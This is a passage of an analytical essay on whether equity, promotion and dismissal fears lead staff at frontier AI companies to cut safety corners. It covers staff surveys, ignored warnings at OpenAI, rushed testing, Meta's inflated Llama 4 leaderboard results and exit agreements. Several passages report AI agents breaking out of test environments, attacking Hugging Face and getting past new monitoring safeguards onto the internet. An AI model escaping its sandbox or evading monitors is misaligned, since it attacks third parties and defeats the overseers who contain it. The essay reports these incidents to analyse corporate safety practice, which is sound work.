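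A more basic problem with all the odds ratios is that each respondent described both the practices and the conditions, at a single point in time. Someone interested in AI ethics is more likely both to follow the practices and to know that her company has a policy. Some people tick more boxes than others. And a bank may write policies and run audits because its regulator requires both. Any of these would produce high odds ratios even if the policy changed nobody's behaviour. But they would inflate the figures for all four conditions, so they don't easily explain why the figure for incentives was lower than the other three.

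Google funded the research, and a large Californian technology company circulated the interview invitation with an assurance that it wouldn't see the data. This corporate involvement may have made some employees more careful about what they said.

### Deadlines, metrics and tiredness

In the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) asked nine people who design, develop or govern AI systems how bias gets into those systems. They described organisations that put speed and efficiency before ethical reflection and enforced ethical standards weakly. When practitioners spent time on fairness, they often had to justify it to colleagues who were thinking about deadlines, budgets and performance metrics. Many projects began with good intentions that weakened as the work sped up and the policies remained vague.

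Of those pressures, only performance metrics are clearly a career incentive, because they affect an employee's rating and perhaps her pay. A team short of time or money would cut corners even if nobody's pay or promotion depended on the result. Nine interviews are too few to show which pressure mattered most or how common any of them is.

Many of Malone-Gawu's interviewees saw regulation as a safeguard, and several wanted binding rules like those in the European Union's AI Act. This makes sense if they cared about fairness but didn't want to be the only ones to slow down for it. Employees competing for promotion and companies competing for customers both have that worry, so the interviewees' support for regulation doesn't show whether they worried more about their own careers or their employers' market share.

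Overwork could also lead people to skip checks. *AI Workers' Inquiry 2026* (2026), by the British union United Tech and Allied Workers, collected testimony from people across the technology industry, including researchers at frontier companies. Its main conclusion was that AI tools seldom remove work and instead "redistribute and intensify it". Some of Boeing's certifying engineers named heavy workloads as a cause of the pressure they felt. An exhausted engineer who reads a log at midnight may miss a dangerous result. She may be working that late because she fears a bad review, or because her team is too small.

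### What staff at frontier companies say

Few researchers have managed to survey frontier company staff directly. The most relevant attempt is an anonymous survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees. AIWI developed it with Coventry University for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers what concerns people are aware of, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies assess concerns, and which channels they could use. These are the right questions for testing the claim. AIWI has promised a report but doesn't appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

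AIWI's survey also shows how hard it is to study this group. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI promises not to track them. To keep out impostors, it instead asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and monitors how people move through the survey. On its website, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" in one place but mentions monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey in another. AIWI may mean different things by "metadata", but an engineer who is afraid of losing $4 million in shares might notice the discrepancy and decide not to complete the survey.

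Interviews described in AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 campaign post, suggest that many current and former staff at frontier AI companies don't know, understand or trust their company's system for reporting problems. One interviewee was uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected a formal report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI did form a reasonably good impression of the system at one or more of the companies. It didn't say how many people it interviewed, and because it campaigns for stronger protections, it may attract people with complaints.

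The remark about subtle consequences describes penalties short of dismissal, whereas much discussion of AI staff concerns the shares they would forfeit if they lost their jobs. An engineer who reports a problem and then gets a dull project keeps her salary, and her existing shares continue to vest, but she loses a chance of promotion and perhaps some future grants. In the rule for speaking up, her loss L is smaller than if the company fired her, but its probability p could be much higher. A 5% chance of losing $4 million and a 50% chance of losing $400,000 cost her the same on average, but the second would be far harder for a court or a journalist to detect.

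*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% of those who had stayed silent said they feared being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% said they feared losing equity or vesting. That 40% would be about a third of all respondents.

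"AI workers" is a loose category that can include people who sell chatbots to dentists. The result would be strong evidence for the claim if it held for the people who decide when to release frontier models. The question also covered minor matters. For example, a developer who thinks a sales demonstration makes the product look slightly too accurate, and doesn't interrupt to say so, has stayed silent about an accuracy concern, even if she told her manager that afternoon. Many people who stayed silent probably broke no duty and endangered nobody, so their silence wouldn't count as unethical conduct.

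The survey suggests that people readily name equity as a reason for keeping quiet. In it, 72% also said they would support a pause on AI capabilities, so many who stayed quiet in meetings presumably had serious worries.

The writer Jasmine Sun, who spends time with AI staff in San Francisco, told 80,000 Hours of a widespread belief that anyone without equity in frontier AI will have no economic leverage in the future, and that their children will suffer for it. This belief may make shares even harder to give up. An engineer who holds it will value her unvested shares at more than their market price, because she sees them as protecting her family from losing its livelihood to AI. Sun's evidence is a set of conversations, many of them at parties, so it can't show how many people think this way. The belief should weaken now that anyone can buy Anthropic's shares, although few people could afford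 to replace several million dollars' worth.

### Worried staff who do speak

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees at AI developers, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the American government for help with a plan to slow AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A slowdown could reduce the value of their own shares, so people who cared only about money would have little reason to sign. The signatures are therefore some evidence that many staff sincerely worry about the risks.

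Signing is weaker evidence that the signatories would risk their careers. An engineer who signs alongside 1,200 colleagues and some of her bosses is unlikely to lose her job, and asking for help with a plan requires no sacrifice until somebody carries it out. The signatories were also a minority, since Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by the end of September. Their support for an industry-wide plan is compatible with the claim, because someone may want everyone to slow down and still rush to release her own model.

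*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen sources said the gap between AI's power and people's ability to control it was widening dangerously fast. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes the co-author of a report commissioned by the American government, who said in March 2024 that the level of concern at leading AI companies was "difficult to overstate". Journalists look for worried people, so these articles don't show what share of the staff are worried.

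Worry alone is not unethical conduct. An employee who fears an unreleased model may be testing it or arguing against its release, and her fear may be why she does the job well. To show that career incentives lead to unethical conduct, researchers would have to find employees who thought a release was unjustified but went along with it because of what they stood to lose. AIWI collected 16 anonymous cases from frontier companies between March 2025 and February 2026, and says the concerns were about safety risks and leadership. These cases can show what happened to people who came forward, but they are unlikely to include anyone who stayed silent for the money.

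### Who answers, and how candidly

People tend to explain their own conduct favorably. "It was unclear who was responsible" is easier to tell an interviewer than "I wanted the promotion", and an engineer may sincerely believe it. This could partly explain why 77% of Smith and colleagues' respondents complained of unclear responsibility and only 37% of missing incentives. But blaming the employer's incentives can also be a comfortable excuse. Most of the Wells Fargo employees who had broken the rules blamed sales pressure, and some of them may simply have been dishonest.

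Some people can't answer interview or survey questions freely. Staff at frontier AI developers work under confidentiality agreements, and a few former employees may have promised never to criticise the company. On a small team, an employee who describes a problem in any detail may identify herself even without giving her name.

Differences in response rates between groups can greatly distort a survey's results. Suppose 250 of a company's 5,000 employees (5%) have kept quiet about a serious risk to protect their careers, and 4% of the other staff answer a survey. If guilt or anger moves 40% of the silent group to answer, they will make up about 34% of respondents. If fear keeps all but 2% of them from answering, they will make up less than 3%. A reader who sees only the result cannot tell which happened, or that the true share is 5% in both cases.

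Researchers can reduce employees' fear of exposure with a method called randomised response. Each employee tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers "yes" whatever the truth is, and if it lands tails, she answers honestly. Nobody else can then tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. Suppose 60% of 1,000 employees say "yes" when asked whether they have kept quiet about a serious risk for the sake of their career. About 50 of those percentage points come from people who tossed heads, and the other 10 come from the half who tossed tails, so about 20% of the staff have kept quiet, give or take six points. Some people would still say "no" after tossing heads because they dislike looking guilty, which would make the estimate too low. If researchers also asked how much unvested equity each respondent had, they could check whether people with more to lose were more likely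 to have kept quiet.

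## Cases of release deadlines, unheeded warnings and inflated results

Internal messages and accounts from people who were there sometimes show how a particular release decision was made, which surveys cannot do. Journalists have used such sources to reconstruct several decisions at OpenAI and Meta, though they have been much better at finding out what people did than why they did it.

### Security warnings at OpenAI

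In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives because they feared the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the two employees, the company took no extra precautions. The New York Times saw the emails and reported on them in September, in a story that Business Standard also published as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

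The two employees said staff had been raising similar worries for months, and the company either ignored them or acted too slowly. A Chinese account of the Times story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), includes a reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri. He said the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognised that it needed to improve faster. In 凤凰网's account, his reply didn't address the two emails.

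The warning looks sound in hindsight. Monitoring is meant to catch intrusions, and OpenAI didn't catch this one when it happened, as eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* noted. In August the company began to monitor its next model much more closely. But reporters look for the warnings that came before a disaster, and we don't know how many others the executives received about risks that never materialized. If staff had sent 50 emails about 50 different risks, ignoring this one would still have been a mistake, but it would be harder to call reckless.

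The executives gave the release date as their reason, and nothing in these accounts shows that pay, promotion or job security influenced them. Employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, make many of the daily decisions about security, though the accounts don't identify who answered the emails. Brockman co-founded the company and has little room for promotion. An executive with a large stake in a company that is preparing to go public has a financial reason to keep releases on schedule, but one who owned no shares might have sent the same reply out of fear of falling behind Anthropic.

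The two employees did speak up. In the rule for when someone does so (M + E > p × L), the problem in their case was E, the good they could expect to do. Stronger protection against retaliation might have led to more emails, but it wouldn't have made the executives act on them.

People who didn't work at OpenAI had a similar experience. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems, and the company at first questioned their methods. In a channel the two companies shared, Stuckey wrote disparagingly about how much trouble the researchers had gone to. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Another group said that its report sat in the official queue until one of its members contacted friends at the company. Employees' fear of losing their jobs doesn't easily explain these cases. The company seems to have been bad at listening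 to anyone who brought it a security problem.

The problem also seems to be older than the fortunes now at stake. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board, and that the first complaints came before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI's shares were worth far less then, so the prospect of an enormous listing can't have started the neglect, though it may have prolonged it. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. That is risky but convenient for staff, and a young company might arrange things that way without any bad motive.

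Elana Widmann, another OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. OpenAI also said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate places with strict access controls. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, thought the cause was competition and wrote in a post quoted by AsiaOne that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

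### Safety tests in a hurry

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is an earlier example of a deadline limiting safety work. The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the model's safety testing into about a week. One insider told the paper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch, and added, "We basically failed at the process." Futurism used the quote as the headline of an article.

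OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. According to The Decoder, a member of the team that tested for severe risks agreed that the team had finished all the tests, but on a compressed timeline, and said the company was rethinking its approach. So OpenAI may have done everything it literally promised. Whether anyone acted unethically depends on whether the people who approved the release thought a week was enough, which they haven't disclosed.

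The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to assess new OpenAI models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both accounts could be true. We would need to know what the testers stopped checking for to judge whether the shorter tests were worse.

OpenAI shared a "deployment safety board" with Microsoft, its main investor, to review new models for major risks before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that such safeguards rarely seemed to slow anything down. NZ Herald carried his account of how Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI staff believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing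 when it found out. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that Bing had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

This looks more like diffusion of responsibility than personal ambition. Each company could assume that the other would object, and a board with members from both had to decide whether to embarrass one of the companies. Nobody has reported what the board members stood to gain or lose.

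### Meta's Llama 4 results

Meta faced questions about whether a result had been exaggerated. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's goal for Llama 4, its next family of models, was to lead the field. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap and very capable model that anyone could download, and Meta had been known for releasing such models.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised that one of the models, Maverick, had come second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Meta's small print said that the score came from an "experimental chat version", which the public couldn't download. The version that Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters.

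*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the release. LMArena disputed parts of the paper and defended private testing as a way to help developers choose a model. But publishing only the best of many variants' scores inflates a company's result even if the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 models are equally good, and luck moves each one's score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. With the same spread, a researcher who runs an evaluation ten times and reports the best run will inflate the result by about 15 points on average.

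Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI group, denied a rumour that the team had trained the models on the test questions. He said users were seeing uneven quality because outside services needed time to set the models up properly. Neither point explained why Meta had advertised the score of a different version.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, was more critical after leaving to start a company. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. LeCun worked in Meta's separate research lab, not on Llama 4, and has long argued that large language models are the wrong route to human-level AI, so he had some reason to judge the work harshly. But his claim about switching models fits LMArena's earlier findings. Reporting the best scores of several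 models as though one model had earned them all is dishonest, and a label in small print only partly excuses it.

Of these cases, Llama 4 best fits the predictions of incentive theory. A leaderboard rank is visible, easy to count and the kind of result that managers at Meta can reward. The job cuts Zuckerberg had announced in January were also a recent reminder that employees could lose their jobs over a bad rating. Holmström's point that stronger rewards encourage manipulation as well as better work applies directly.

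This evidence shows that an incentive existed, but not that it influenced anyone. We don't know who chose the experimental version, or whether that person's performance rating depended on the score. A senior manager may have ordered its use, or the marketing staff may not have understood how it differed from the released version. LeCun blamed pressure from Zuckerberg to develop AI faster, which he thought had made the team prefer safe, proven ideas to new ones. Career concerns can make people cautious in the same way.

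LeCun also said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole group. If so, inflating the results hurt people's careers. Those who chose the numbers may still have been trying to advance their careers, since they may have expected at the time that nobody would check.

### Economic research at OpenAI

An organisation can also mislead people by choosing which true results to publish. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release research on AI's economic downsides. At least two employees, including the economist Tom Cunningham, had reportedly left over the restrictions. According to techyes' *Former OpenAI employees say they left because the company was too restrictive*, Cunningham wrote in a parting message that the team felt a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as "a de facto advocacy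 arm for OpenAI".

OpenAI disagreed, telling Wired that its economists did rigorous work and that it had expanded the team's remit. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had told staff that OpenAI should both talk about hard subjects and build solutions to them, because it was not just a research institution and was putting the technology into the world.

One can accept Kwon's argument and still worry about the result. Suppose a company's economists complete ten sound studies. Five find that AI is destroying jobs, and five find that it isn't. The company publishes all five reassuring studies and one of the others. Every figure it publishes is correct, but a reader would think the evidence was five to one in AI's favour. No law obliges a company to publish its research, but a company comes close to breaking a duty of honesty if it lets policymakers believe they are seeing an impartial sample.

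Cunningham's departure seems to count against the claim about incentives, since someone who could be kept quiet by pay would have stayed. The colleagues who remained would tell us more. An economist might drop a study of layoffs because a manager told her to, or because she guessed that it would not help her get promoted. Only the second is clearly a career motive, though the first becomes one if she obeys out of fear for her job. Wired's sources described restrictions imposed on the team, which suggests that the decisions came from management.

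Departures like these may also change the makeup of the team. If the economists who care most about publishing unfavorable findings resign, their employer may not need to restrict what the next team publishes.

### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned and published an essay about the company in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He called its culture "broken", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which took its quotations from the news site TechCrunch. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reports that in the same period OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, after they accused the company of putting its corporate interests first. TechCrunch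 reported no link between their dismissal and Robinson's resignation.

Robinson mainly objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI, he never met a colleague with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or keeping a reactor from melting down.

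The quoted passages list habits, hiring and haste as causes, and don't mention anyone's shares or promotion. Robinson admitted that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for change, but said he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider it. People can be that busy because they want a good review, or because their leaders have set an impossible schedule. Robinson concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside, which suggests he was thinking more about the company's situation than its employees' pay.

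He was well placed to see how safety work fitted into a launch, and a company's official reports would not contain a complaint like his. It is still one person's view, and a colleague who thought the culture was fine would have had no reason to resign or write about it. He disclosed in the essay that he had hired a public relations firm, but said the decision to speak was his alone.

Pusateri replied that OpenAI was making significant changes to its testing and monitoring, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". By then the company could cite several examples.

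### Decisions that cost time or money

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that the company trained to work on long tasks and let some staff use internally. The model failed in new ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and restored limited access only after writing new tests and adding more monitoring. Few outsiders would have known if the company had carried on, so this is fairly good evidence that some of its people take such problems seriously, although we have only its own account.

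The decisions after the Hugging Face break-in were more public. On 7 August, OpenAI said it was delaying its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a frontier company slowing down a model for that reason. OpenAI then disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, stayed on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and product work continued.

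The new safeguards also required a lot of computing power and staff. Forkast estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the supervised models. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters.

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, initially to a limited group of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That was 27 days after OpenAI announced the delay. The company was bringing in about $40 billion a year, compared with more than $65 billion for Anthropic, according to estimates in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). If we guess, only to get a sense of scale, that the new model would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 5%, 27 days without it cost about $150 million. This is a lot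 of money but a tiny fraction of the company's value. Permanently losing customers to a rival could have cost much more.

At the end of September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. 凤凰网 reported that it did so because researchers had raised concerns about safety. 94.5 WPTI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) described the release as delayed and reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's standards. In this case managers seem to have acted on researchers' concerns. A release that week would also have been badly timed, since the announcement came a day before the Times published its story about the ignored emails and a few days after OpenAI had admitted that its latest model had got past its new safeguards and onto the internet.

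These decisions show that OpenAI's leaders don't always put speed first. They are weaker evidence of what the same leaders would do if nobody were watching, because most of the decisions came after a public failure. Before July, a rushed test was likely to go unnoticed, but everyone would have noticed a late release. After July, the people who approved a test that led to another break-in would have faced far more blame. Holmstrom's theory of career concerns predicts that managers will become more cautious in that situation, even if their consciences haven't changed. But the executives also learned from the break-in that their models were more dangerous than they had thought, which would lead an honest person to slow down as well.

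OpenAI had also promised in its Preparedness Framework, a published policy on dangerous abilities, to "halt further development" of any model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) explained that the policy is voluntary, although European law now requires frontier companies to have one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. Halting some of the work on a model that might be Critical is a reasonable reading of the promise, though a stricter reading would require halting all of it. Under either reading, the pause was not purely a voluntary act for the public's benefit, because OpenAI had already committed to halting work.

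A promise can help an employee who wants to slow down, because she can cite it and her manager will find it more embarrassing to refuse. The two employees who wrote about monitoring seem to have had no such promise to cite.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares, and Anthropic had stopped testing its own models on cybersecurity problems after disclosing breaches on 30 July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But in mid-August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of the companies' usual roles. Staff at both companies stood to gain a great deal from a successful listing, so money alone can't explain why OpenAI paused and Anthropic didn't. Anthropic may have judged the risk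 differently, or had better safeguards already.

Some observers credit OpenAI with openness. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, an article on the reorganisation of the company's Preparedness team, observed that a company indifferent to how its safety record looked would have had easier options than disclosing the break-in. That seems right, but a company can care more about how its safety record looks than about safety.

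### Career motives, executive orders and competition

Of these cases, Llama 4 most strongly suggests individual career motives, because somebody had to choose a flattering version of the model, and that choice would have made the team look good to its managers. Even in this case, the only evidence is a plausible incentive and a misleading result, and no testimony connects them.

In the other OpenAI cases, some employees wanted to be more careful or candid than their superiors did. Two of them asked for better monitoring, and executives responded by citing a release date. Economists who wanted to publish said the company restricted them. Paying these employees differently would probably have changed little, but a rule letting someone other than the product's backers decide when testing was complete might have changed a lot.

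Competition helps explain why the executives hurried. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference, which is the timing we would expect if the companies were racing. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their own models escaped from test environments, as 凤凰网 noted. One company's promotion system is unlikely to have caused similar mistakes at several companies at about the same time. However, the companies pay their staff in similar ways, so this isn't decisive.

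At the top of a company, the three explanations are hard to distinguish. An executive who orders a faster test because a rival is catching up is responding to competition, but she may also own shares that will fall if the rival wins, and she may not be sure of her own reasons. To her engineers, the decision is an order from above.

These cases do not show that career motives are rare. At Wells Fargo, the clearest evidence about motives came from lawyers who searched the bank's internal documents. Nobody outside OpenAI or Meta has published a comparable search of their records, so reporters have had to rely on a few emails and the people who were willing to talk. More evidence may emerge when OpenAI lists its shares, because listed American companies must normally disclose how they pay their top executives. Investors could then see whether any of those executives' bonuses depend on releasing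 models on time.

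## Cases of equity, dismissal and speaking out

Former employees are often the best people to ask about a company, because they know how it works and no longer have a salary or promotion there to lose. But for several years, many former OpenAI employees had promised never to criticise the company, and outsiders did not know about these promises.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then criticised the company, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars.

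Most worries about equity at AI companies concern unvested shares, but OpenAI was threatening to take vested ones, so employees couldn't protect themselves by waiting for their shares to vest.

The wording had been standard since 2019, according to Business Insider. Piper found that some people had only seven days to sign, although their original contracts had allowed 60. OpenAI pushed back when at least two of them asked for longer, but it seems to have given more time to those who insisted. The agreements bound hundreds of former employees, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post about how to find out who was still under one. Many of the company's current staff didn't know the agreements existed.

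Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described Microsoft's test of Bing, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Jacob Hilton, who had left a year earlier, signed. After the story broke, he wrote on social media that he had done so only to avoid losing his vested equity.

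Hilton's statement is unusually direct evidence, because in most cases nobody can say why an employee kept quiet. It shows that at least one person promised silence for money, but not that he had anything alarming to reveal. Signing such a promise is unethical conduct, as defined here, only if it leads someone to break a duty or hide a risk they think is unjustified. Many who signed probably thought the agreement was routine paperwork, or that the right to complain about a former employer wasn't worth millions of dollars.

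Sam Altman apologised the day after the first Vox story. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity", that the provision should never have existed, and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then reported that Altman had signed company documents giving OpenAI the power to cancel equity, though he may not have read them closely. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for how long it had lasted.

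OpenAI never took anyone's shares, but this doesn't show that the threat was harmless, because a company doesn't have to carry out a threat that everyone obeys. Employees decide whether to speak up based on how likely they think retaliation is, whatever executives privately intend.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from the agreements and removing the clause from its exit paperwork. OpenAI made an exception for agreements in which it had also promised not to criticise the employee. Former staff still needed OpenAI's permission to sell their shares, and Piper had found that the company used this requirement as a threat too. In June OpenAI agreed to let former employees sell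 on the same terms as current ones.

This reversal resembles the rises in unemployment benefits that Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied, because it suddenly reduced what hundreds of people stood to lose by speaking out without changing what they knew. If the agreements had been keeping them quiet, public criticism from former OpenAI staff should have risen more after 23 May than criticism from former staff of other AI companies. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the comparison would be imperfect because the scandal itself gave former OpenAI staff something new to criticise.

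Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that some departing staff had signed them. He said the company was removing the clauses and wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern. There is no sign that Anthropic threatened to take back vested shares.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Twelve days after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks and to stop using vested equity to punish it. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accepted that employees should normally try such a system before going public, but wanted to be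 free to warn the public directly until their company had one.

The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with outsiders, and that laws protecting whistleblowers mostly cover reports of illegal acts. Some of them said they feared retaliation. The signatories did not describe any particular danger that a company had concealed.

The pattern of signatures fits that fear quite well. All four current OpenAI employees, who had more to lose, signed anonymously, while five of the seven former employees used their names. But the numbers are very small, and some people may have stayed anonymous just to avoid awkwardness with colleagues. Neel Nanda signed by name while working at Google DeepMind and was still leading a research team there more than a year later.

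Equity can also give people a reason to speak up on the company's behalf. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and the vast majority of employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless he came back. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that their shares would be worth millions of dollars if OpenAI continued as a conventional startup. But the board had explained very little, and many employees liked Altman or were angry at how the board had treated him. To separate these motives, we would need to know whether new hires with little equity were as keen to sign as long-serving employees.

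### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his first shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. In the post announcing his resignation, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 115 million views.

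Coxon hasn't said how much he gave up. For example, an employee granted $4 million in shares over four years would receive an eighth of them, or $500,000, after a six-month wait. Someone who cared mainly about money would have worked the extra two months and then resigned, so it is hard to believe that Coxon was exaggerating the danger for profit.

His case is weaker evidence about the colleagues who stayed. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so he wasn't accusing anyone of hiding misconduct, although four months is a short time to discover any. He was worried about what would come next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. That argument is about competition between companies, and it would apply even if Anthropic paid everyone a flat salary.

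Coxon still held OpenAI shares, and he was warning about the whole industry, so the shares gave him a small reason to keep quiet. A warning that hurt only Anthropic might have made them slightly more valuable.

Other researchers have resigned over safety, notably from Google, but Mills observed that they had worked there for years and that their stock had presumably vested. We would expect this if equity delays resignations, but also if people take years to become worried. A company could check by comparing employees' resignation dates with their vesting dates. If equity is holding worried employees back, they should be especially likely to resign just after a large block of shares vests.

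### Dismissals with two explanations

An employee who doesn't care about her shares may still need her job. Several people say that OpenAI or xAI dismissed them for raising concerns. OpenAI denies this, and xAI had not publicly responded in detail when the case against it began.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature for sexual content in ChatGPT. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this happened within weeks of her objecting to the launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues present her case as part of a pattern but concede that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. They are campaigning for a new law, and Koch founded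 AIWI, the nonprofit that surveys AI employees.

Both explanations could be partly true. A manager may ignore a complaint against a colleague she values but thoroughly investigate the same kind of complaint against someone who keeps opposing a launch. The company could then show a genuine complaint and a proper investigation, even though the employee would have kept her job if she had stayed quiet about the launch.

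Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and its owner SpaceX in June 2026. Kim claims to have lost the job for repeatedly warning managers about Grok, xAI's chatbot. iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026) lists misinformation, bias, security flaws and dangerous outputs among the concerns. Kim was reportedly due to present some of them inside the company, but xAI ended Kim's employment first.

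The timing is suggestive, but a complaint gives only one side's case, and Kim had not yet proved any of it in court. If the case gets far enough, xAI may have to hand over internal messages about the decision, which could be much better evidence than either side's public statements. A settlement would probably keep the messages private.

### The three OpenAI researchers

The best-documented dispute concerns three OpenAI safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom the company dismissed around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

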